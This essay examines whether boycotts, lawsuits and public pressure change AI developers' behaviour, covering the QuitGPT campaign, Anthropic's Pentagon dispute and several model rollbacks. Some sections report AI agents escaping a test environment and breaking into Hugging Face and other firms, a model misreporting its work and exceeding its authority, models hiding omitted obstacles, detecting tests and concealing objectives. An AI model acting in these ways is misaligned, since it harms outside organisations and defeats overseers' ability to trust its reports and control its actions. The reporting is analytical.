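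Before OpenAI signed the contract, Google and OpenAI employees used an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" to ask their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands on domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. The letter had more than 200 signatures when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) appeared on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March the letter had nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

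OpenAI's signatories were therefore a small minority, at least at first. But The Decoder reported that OpenAI employees also questioned the deal in public after the announcement. Altman wrote to his staff first, which suggests he was worried about losing their trust.

Resignations are a weaker explanation for the amendment. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned over the controversy, but Fortune reported her departure eight days after the contract was amended. Altman may have feared resignations, but there is no public evidence that the threat of them changed the contract.

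Legal criticism best explains the new wording, since cancelled subscriptions could not have shown OpenAI which words to change. Critics had objected that the original clause covered only private information, and the phrase "commercially acquired" addresses that objection. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said it had become clear over the weekend that the first version "left legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about new ways AI could enable surveillance that the law already allows. TechRadar quotes him adding that the world should not have to rely on trusting AI companies or intelligence agencies.

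The Pentagon had its own reasons to agree to the amendment, which left the contract's permission for all lawful uses in place and helped the Pentagon present Anthropic as the unreasonable side. An official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The official said the Pentagon had held a reasonable discussion with OpenAI, and accused Anthropic of pursuing personal vendettas.

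Customers probably added to the pressure. OpenAI could see cancellations and uninstalls as they happened, and Claude's place at the top of the App Store gave reporters a simple way to show that the deal was unpopular. But three days was too short for lost subscriptions to do much financial damage, and Altman's explanation was about how the deal looked. In other industries too, threats to reputation have usually influenced companies more than lost sales have.

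A comparison with Google slightly strengthens the case that OpenAI's customers made a difference, although two companies are too few to establish it. Most of the letter's early signatories worked at Google, yet by early May the company had its own Pentagon deal, and about a thousand people had signed a further letter of protest. An interviewee in Fortune (2026) said that Google had made organising harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after an earlier staff revolt over military work. Google faced opposition from staff but no consumer boycott on the scale of QuitGPT. Its deal was also a problem for the boycotters, because QuitGPT had recommended Google's Gemini as one of the alternatives to ChatGPT.

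OpenAI's concession was also much smaller than the campaign's demands. The organisers want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to technology companies' political funds. They also want the company to refuse any use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI says it already forbids those uses, but it kept the contract and has not given outsiders a way to check. The organisers say they will end the boycott only once they can verify that OpenAI has met their demands.

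OpenAI's business with the federal government outside the Pentagon continued to grow. During a trial, it charged each federal agency $1 a year, and 3.5 million federal employees used ChatGPT. In September it replaced the trial price with a 50 percent discount on its standard rates, under a deal lasting more than two years, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million, but it was growing quickly enough to afford the loss. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion within months of the dispute, and its paid consumer subscriptions more than doubled, according to company figures in Quartz. Anthropic said in its autumn prospectus that government contracts brought in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, as Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect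 business* reported.

The designation threatened more than the contract, because Hegseth had implied that companies doing business with the military could no longer do business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the law covered only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the formal letter of 4 March matched this narrower reading and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

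Even the narrow version gives contractors a reason to avoid Claude. A supplier may not know, for example, whether the ban covers a payroll system that has Claude built in and also serves staff on a Pentagon contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

The Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove Claude within 180 days, and by mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other systems (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic warned investors that the events might cause material losses of revenue, and that customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Companies list such risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't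 show that many customers had left.

Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. They have so far ended differently:

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement statute that defines the risk as coming from an "adversary" | A 2018 act that covers manipulation by "any person" |
| Latest ruling | 27 August: a district court set the designation aside | 25 September: an appeals court upheld the ban by 2 votes to 1 |
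| Main reasoning | Enforcing limits in a contract in good faith is not an adversary's sabotage | Training Claude to refuse tasks "manipulates" the product, whatever the motive |

The California court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. The Washington court disagreed, holding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. It was also sceptical about the harm to Anthropic's reputation, noting that investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after the ban.

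The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies may still use Claude (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

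The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but ruled against it anyway. If the decision stands, any developer that builds a limit into a model risks exclusion from military work whenever the Pentagon dislikes the limit. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that this would discourage companies from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The consumers who moved to Claude made refusal much less costly for Anthropic, but a company that depended more on military contracts could not count on consumers to offset its losses in the same way.

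### Later and broader boycott calls

QuitGPT launched a new appeal in June, after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. This time the group objected to the company's power and political influence in general, comparing OpenAI to a "greedy optimization" algorithm that pursues short-term gains and ignores later consequences. By then the group claimed on its website that four million people had taken action, an estimate that still combined signatures, social media shares and app data, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, called for a broader boycott.

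Neither call produced a measured effect like the one in late February. OpenAI's total users kept rising through the summer, and Claude's downloads were slowing by September. The first appeal had also been easier to join, because people in March could respond to a deal announced that weekend by switching to the company that had just refused similar terms. The later complaint about the power of AI companies applies to Anthropic and Google as well, and OpenAI could not resolve it by amending a single contract clause.

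The organisers have pursued more specific goals at universities. They told Psst.org that one supporter at the University of Edinburgh had gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. About 4,200 people would have to cancel $20-a-month subscriptions to match that amount.

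## Other releases and rules changed after public pressure

OpenAI's reworded Pentagon contract is one of several cases since 2024 in which an AI company faced public pressure over a product or rule. The table lists eight more. The day counts start at the event that set off the pressure, such as a launch or lawsuit, and end when the company's change took effect.

| Case | Who pressed | What they wanted | Days | What changed | Did it last? |
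|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and minors, from October 2024 | Parents in court, regulators, legislators | Protection for children | 399 | No open-ended chats for under-18s | No known reversal |
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users and AI experts | A less flattering ChatGPT | 4 | OpenAI withdrew the update | Yes |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Paying users | The old model back | 1 | OpenAI restored it for subscribers | About six months |
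| ChatGPT and minors, August 2025 | Parents in court, then regulators | Parental controls and age checks | 34 | Parental controls | Yes; OpenAI added age estimates in 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report, August 2025 | 60 British legislators | Prompt reports on new models | – | Google announced no new rule | – |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Governments and regulators | An end to the images | 12 | X restricted image editing | Partly; an EU ban followed |
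| ChatGPT's "adult mode", March 2026 | Staff and investors | No erotic chatbot | Unknown | OpenAI shelved it | On hold when last reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No one made a specific demand | – | – | OpenAI cancelled the release | A successor came out 50 days later |

Lasting changes most often followed pressure from courts, regulators or legislators. Three of the four clearest examples did: the limits at Character.AI, ChatGPT's parental controls and the restrictions on Grok. The fourth, the withdrawal of the flattering update, followed complaints from users and experts.

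These cases are not a random sample, so three out of four is not a reliable estimate of how often public pressure works. Like famous boycotts, the best-known cases are mostly ones in which a company gave way. Lawsuits and official inquiries also leave dated documents, so their influence is easier to trace than that of customers who quietly cancel.

### Users who objected to flattery, and users who missed it

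On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The new version praised almost any idea a user suggested, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. Users, AI experts and former executives complained. Four days after the update, OpenAI restored an earlier version and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the new one had been "overly flattering or agreeable".

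OpenAI later explained how the update had passed its checks. Its tests of the model's behaviour before the launch had generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not told its testers to look for flattery, and none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery.

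In the short run, users had favoured the worse model, and OpenAI would have kept the update if it had relied only on its trial users' preferences. Public criticism corrected the mistake because people could compare examples of the chatbot's advice and see a pattern that a single flattered user might miss. There is strong evidence that the criticism caused the reversal, since OpenAI undid exactly what people had complained about within days. The change was also easy to make, because the company still had the earlier version and lost nothing by going back to it.

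In August 2025, users pushed in the other direction after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Subscribers complained about the new model's performance and personality, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users a day later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI GPT-5 model faces backlash, company brings back legacy models for customers* (2025). Complaints had filled a public question-and-answer session with Altman on Reddit, and some subscribers were cancelling, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025). Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 did better in most ways, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

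This is one of the clearest cases of customers changing a developer's release policy. The people complaining were paying customers who wanted one specific thing, and OpenAI could supply it at once. But critics considered the model they wanted less safe. GPT-4o had a reputation for telling people what they wanted to hear even without the April update, and some users had become emotionally attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

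Their success was temporary. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to a newer one. TechRadar reported renewed anger, but OpenAI went ahead with the removal (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid API.

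OpenAI justified the removal by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The share was higher among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers. With about 900 million weekly users, 0.1 percent would be at most 900,000 people, or nearly 2 percent of the roughly 50 million subscribers. These users still had much less leverage than users had in August, when the change affected everyone at once. OpenAI also had six months after August to build the features they liked into newer models.

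### Lawsuits over harm to minors

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into a harmful emotional relationship. The company immediately announced some new protections but continued to let teenagers use the chatbots.

The larger change took another year. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. By the time of the announcement, more families had sued. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered Character.AI, OpenAI and five other companies to explain how they protected children, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The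 company listed questions from regulators among its reasons, which is better evidence that pressure influenced the decision than timing alone.

OpenAI moved faster. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with GPT-4o. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. Among other things, they asked the court to order parental controls and age checks. OpenAI announced parental controls the same day and launched them on 29 September. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off some features. They can also receive an alert if the system detects signs that the child may be at risk of self-harm.

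No court had ordered either company to make these changes. The lawsuits had an effect before any verdict because they made the harm public and exposed the companies to damages. Legislators and regulators then took up the same complaints, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of the lawsuits. Customers are easier to rule out as the main cause, since neither company was facing a large boycott over the issue.

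Character.AI gave up much more than OpenAI did, because it stopped offering its main product to an entire group of users. OpenAI kept its teenage users and added settings that help only if a parent knows about them and the teenager agrees to link accounts. In January 2026, it partly addressed that weakness by starting to estimate which users were under 18 and automatically applying extra protections to them. How much safer children became is not clear from these changes.

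### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, can reply publicly to posts on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or wearing even less, and it posted the results. Some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

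India's government ordered X on 2 January to deal with the problem within 72 hours. A week later, X limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the images, but X was now charging for the feature, and the British government called the change insulting to victims. Over the next few days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. On 14 January, California's attorney general opened another, and X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

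X's first response would have kept the revenue. The company went further only once governments were closing off markets and threatening penalties. The restrictions were still incomplete, because reporters could get Grok to produce such images weeks later.

The more durable change came from legislators, because a company can't withdraw from a legal ban when public attention fades, and its competitors have to obey it too. Public outcry led the European Union to amend its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, which create sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and the European Commission announced that the ban had begun to apply in December 2026. But the same amendment also postponed the Act's broader duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

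### Legislators without legal power

Legislators achieve much less through pressure when they have no law to use. In August 2025, 60 members of the British Parliament signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises from the Seoul summit by publishing its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. They wanted the company to treat a model as released once the public could use it, to say when it would publish its safety reports, and to disclose which governments and outside bodies had tested the model.

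Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had labelled the first public version of the model "experimental", so the dispute was partly about what counted as a release. If a voluntary promise doesn't define "release", the company can choose the definition. The letter came more than four months after Google published the report, so the signatories had little left to demand for that model. They could embarrass Google, but they had no power to fine it, as Ofcom had over X in the Grok case.

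### Objections before a launch

Companies sometimes change a plan before customers see the product. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely shelved an "adult mode" for ChatGPT after employees and investors raised concerns, according to Business Today (2026), which cited the Financial Times. They feared that a sexualised chatbot could make people emotionally dependent and expose minors to explicit material. Investors are rarely reported to use their influence over anything other than growth. But OpenAI was also dropping side projects to concentrate on its main products, so it might have shelved the feature anyway.

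*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved customer by customer, because of security concerns. By 1 September, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most advanced OpenAI model available to the public, according to Reuters reporter Seetharaman, so any special restriction on that version had lasted about two months at most. Unlike boycotters, a government can ask for such a delay before the public knows there is anything to object to.

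### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of these disputes were about harm to users or to people in photographs, but in July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had given hundreds of them a cybersecurity test in a supposedly isolated environment, and they got out. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

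OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. The company had also found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the top tier in its safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, named the break-in and this evidence as signs of growing risk.

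OpenAI slowed down even though Anthropic, its closest competitor, did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own precautions were good enough for it to continue. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic race models, in which a company never slows down alone. However, the pause was short, and OpenAI had its own reasons to fix its security because its agents had just attacked another business.

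Anthropic and Meta also separately reported that their models had escaped from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). By mid-September, the break-in and a series of resignations had caused widespread alarm. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that Bengio told AFP humanity was "losing control" of AI.

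### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it in October with an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, it said that it would not release the new version. The Wall Street Journal's report, carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, describes two areas in which internal tests found the model worse than its predecessor:

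- **Honesty about its work.** It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done.
- **Staying within its authority.** It pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

The model had improved at finishing difficult tasks without help and was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist through difficulties. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work to users, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*.

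There are good reasons to believe the test results mattered. Jain named specific failures, and the announcement came at an awkward time for OpenAI, the day before its annual conference for software developers and the same day Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. He also doubted that the delay was a publicity stunt to make the model seem powerful, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

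But OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. AI executives were to meet President Trump the following day. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. The company said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models, but a product known to exceed its authority would have been especially hard to defend after a summer in which other agents had exceeded theirs.

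OpenAI also lost less by giving up the release than the word "scrapped" suggests. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks. A separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out the day after the announcement, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI kept the underlying model to train further versions from it, so most of the work was not wasted.

The most likely explanation combines both motives. The tests explain why OpenAI held back this model, and the events of the summer help explain why the standard was strict enough to stop it. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has strengthened its requirements since the Hugging Face incident and that these requirements slow its releases. This doesn't show how much of the change came from public alarm and how much from the company's own shock at what its agents had done. No customer had asked OpenAI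 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, so the case is weak evidence for consumer power.

Outsiders couldn't check the decision either. On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson thought OpenAI was probably right about the newer version, but considered it reckless to let companies with a financial interest in releasing a model decide whether it is safe.

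### Resignations and Bengio's call to leave

Staff at both leading companies resigned in protest that autumn. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September after about four months, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Senator Bernie Sanders cited him when inviting colleagues to a private briefing on the dangers of AI. The conservative site RedState reported in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) that a communications firm with links to the AI safety movement had worked with Coxon, although he had told Fox News that he had not worked with third parties. The firm's involvement would make the publicity less spontaneous without making his warning any less likely to be right.

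Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that every frontier company underspends on safety because of competition. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face partly by luck.

David Robinson's resignation bears more directly on OpenAI's releases, because he had led the writing of its safety reports for 12 frontier models. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he objected to the company's habit of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that they grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He thought stronger incentives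 for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

The order of events limits what these departures can explain. Coxon resigned before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but he had worked for Anthropic. Robinson's essay appeared five days after the decision, so his public protest can't have caused it, though he may have argued for caution inside the company earlier. OpenAI answered him by citing its recent restraint, saying "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. It added that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

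On 8 October, Bengio (2026) published an open letter urging employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He addressed it to researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had once dismissed the risks, believing what he needed to believe to continue research he loved. OpenAI's main defence against this argument is the same answer it gave Robinson, that it already slows down when necessary.

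Following Bengio's advice could leave fewer people to object from inside, as Hirschman warned about exit in general. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. If they had already resigned, the model might have gone on sale. But people who stay to improve a company may persuade themselves that they are succeeding, and a public resignation can reach legislators who would never hear about an internal complaint. Resignations would put the most pressure on a company if it could not easily replace some of the people leaving, but Coxon had been at Anthropic for only a few months.

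### The successor in November

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reported that by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's overall index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on that index, ahead of Gemini's 60 but behind Claude's 65. OpenAI had fallen behind for a while, though nobody outside the company can say whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have prevented it.

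The successor still had some problems of the kind that stopped the earlier model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent that substantially reduced these omissions. It also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

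OpenAI's new rules for training may outlast its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. On the day of that decision, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. It also said that frontier training should run without live internet access. These rules address the failures at Hugging Face more directly than cancelling a product does, since the agents that broke in were internal models. OpenAI can still relax the rules, and customers would be unlikely to notice.

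## What customers cannot discipline

Customers can leave a company whose product fails them. The threat of losing customers is much weaker against dangers that fall mostly on strangers, that customers can't see, or that leave them no chance to choose differently next time. The most serious risks in developers' safety frameworks, such as help with biological weapons, tend to have all three features.

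### Harm to people who never bought the product

An external harm is damage to people who are neither the seller nor the buyer of a product. Factory smoke is the usual example, because the factory's customers may live hundreds of miles away.

Suppose delaying a model by a month for more safety testing would cost a developer $1 billion in profit and avert $5 billion of expected harm (the possible damage multiplied by its probability). Only a tenth of that harm would have fallen on the developer's customers.

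| Group | Gain or loss from the delay |
|---|---|
| Customers | +$0.5 billion |
| Everyone else | +$4.5 billion |
| The developer | −$1 billion |
| Total | +$4 billion |

The delay is worthwhile for society. But even if customers knew how much safer the delay made them and paid the developer the full value of that safety, the developer would still lose $500 million by waiting. Customers' payments could cover the cost of the delay only if they bore at least a fifth of the harm.

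These numbers are invented, but a cost of $1 billion a month isn't far-fetched. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. The calculation also assumes that customers care only about themselves. Some will give something up to protect strangers, as people who left ChatGPT over autonomous weapons presumably did, which narrows the gap.

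### What share prices show

Studies of corporate misconduct offer a rough test of this argument. When news of wrongdoing breaks, the company's share price usually falls. Researchers subtract the fines and damages investors expect and treat the rest of the fall as lost reputation, meaning the business the company will lose because people no longer trust it.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38 percent of their market value as the news came out. For a company worth $1 billion, that loss of $380 million would break down roughly as follows:

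- $93 million corrects a share price that the false accounts had inflated.
- $33 million reflects expected legal penalties.
- $253 million is lost reputation, because investors, customers and suppliers will now want better terms or go elsewhere.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as they paid in legal penalties, so nearly all of the loss came from those penalties and not from damage to their reputations. A later paper, *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019), got the same result from the original data. In more recent cases, it found smaller falls in share prices and again no significant loss of reputation.

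This is probably because fraud hurts people the company has to deal with again, such as its lenders and suppliers, whereas pollution mostly hurts neighbours, who may have nothing to withhold from the company.

Reputation should matter more when the victims are customers, as passengers in an air crash are. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that airlines' shares fell after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not after others. The damage may not last, though. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage cites this and several other studies and calls the long-term effect on share prices "seemingly limited".

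The contrast between fraud and pollution fits the theory, but it comes from separate studies of very different offences. A fraud serious enough for federal action may be worse than a typical breach of a pollution rule. The pollution data are also incomplete. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, reports that the researchers had documented fines for only 148 of the 478 violations they studied. An average reputational loss near zero also doesn't rule out a large loss after a famous disaster.

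If the pattern carries over to AI, a developer that misled business customers about what it did with their data could expect a penalty like the one for fraud. A developer whose weak safeguards helped someone attack a hospital that had never bought its product would be more like the polluter, and would mainly face legal consequences.

### Safety that buyers can't judge

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described qualities that buyers can't judge even after using a product. A driver who pays for a new gearbox, for instance, may never learn whether the old one needed replacing. Economists call products with such qualities credence goods, because buyers have to take the seller's word.

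Customers can rarely tell from experience how well an AI model is protected against rare disasters. Suppose one model has a 1-in-100 chance of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance. The chance of a year without such an event is 99 percent for the first and 99.9 percent for the second, so their customers will almost certainly have the same experience even though the first model is ten times as dangerous.

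Airlines show what this does to competition. In Savage's model, a passenger picks the safer of two airlines if avoiding a crash is worth more to them than

(difference in fare) ÷ (difference in crash risk)

If the safer airline charges $10 more and its risk of a crash is lower by one in a million, passengers who value avoiding a crash at more than $10 million pay the extra, and the rest take the cheaper flight. In theory, airlines should offer different levels of safety, as hotels offer different levels of comfort, both to suit these two groups and to avoid a price war.

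In practice, airlines hardly compete on safety. Similar airlines in the same region usually have safety records that statisticians can't tell apart, and airlines rarely mention a rival's record in their advertising. Savage argues that this is because passengers wouldn't notice better-than-average safety and so wouldn't pay for it.

Airlines still take a great deal of care, because after a crash they lose an aircraft and some of their customers, and they pay compensation and higher insurance premiums. In the model, a sensible airline spends more on prevention at least until another dollar would save only a dollar in expected crash costs. An AI developer has a similar minimum, but it could be very low, since it depends on how much of the damage the developer would have to pay for.

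Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that developers might not know how safe their own systems were, and reliable testing has since become harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning as it prepared to go public, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

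### Models that nobody buys

A developer can also cause harm with a model it has never sold. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026 in which models under test broke into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was one. In the others, Claude broke into three organisations that Anthropic declined to name, Google's Gemini into three companies, and Meta's Muse into one.

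The victims had not agreed to take part in a test. Customers had no chance to object beforehand and often couldn't object promptly afterwards. Anthropic found its three cases only by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed Gemini's May break-ins in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them.

Internal use also creates less visible risks. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic told investors that a misaligned model could undermine this work or introduce weaknesses into later models. A customer who bought one of those later models would have no way to trace a flaw back to its source. In his November essay, Amodei called for risk assessments that cover models used inside the companies, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to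 improve safety*.

### Two decisions in one week

Anthropic's customers seemed to respond very differently to two decisions it made in February 2026. On the 24th, the company replaced its promise to pause with weaker terms in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. On the 26th, it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Over the next two days, Claude's daily US downloads doubled.

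The download figures can't show that customers care about military use but not about catastrophic risk. Many of the newcomers may never have heard of the promise to pause, which had interested only specialists, while the quarrel with the Pentagon involved the president and led the news. Any existing customers who left over version 3.0 also wouldn't show up in the figures, because so many more people were arriving.

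Someone who knew about both decisions could still reasonably have chosen Claude. OpenAI and Google also had clauses that let them relax their safeguards in response to rivals, so no developer was obviously stricter. A subscription also funds the whole company, so a customer can't pay to support its policy on surveillance while withholding money over its policy on pauses.

The two decisions also differed in whom they protected. American users could easily imagine the government assembling a file on them. A pause in training would have protected people all over the world, few of them customers, against a danger that might never arrive. The argument about external harm could explain why customers reacted differently to the two decisions, but so could the simpler fact that one story was much better known.

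The episode shows that a company can weaken its central safety promise and, within days, gain customers who admire its restraint. User growth is therefore poor evidence that a company's overall safety policy has improved. A better test of how customers respond to a weakened promise would look at cancellations at a developer and its rivals after it weakened one in a week with little other news.

### No second purchase

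Market discipline usually depends on people buying something, learning how good it is, and deciding whether to buy it again. Brookings' *Airlines Are Safer Than Ever* points out that Air Florida went out of business after one of its planes crashed into the Potomac River, and that ValuJet had to re-emerge under a new name after a crash in the Everglades. Passengers died, but millions of other people learned from the crashes and could choose another airline.

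A sufficiently large AI catastrophe would leave few people able to switch developers. Customers would learn that a developer had been careless only after the damage was done, and switching would not repair any of it.

Even when customers act in time, they may switch to a developer that does worse on safety. Someone who leaves OpenAI could choose Anthropic, which has a slightly better grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, or xAI, which has an F.

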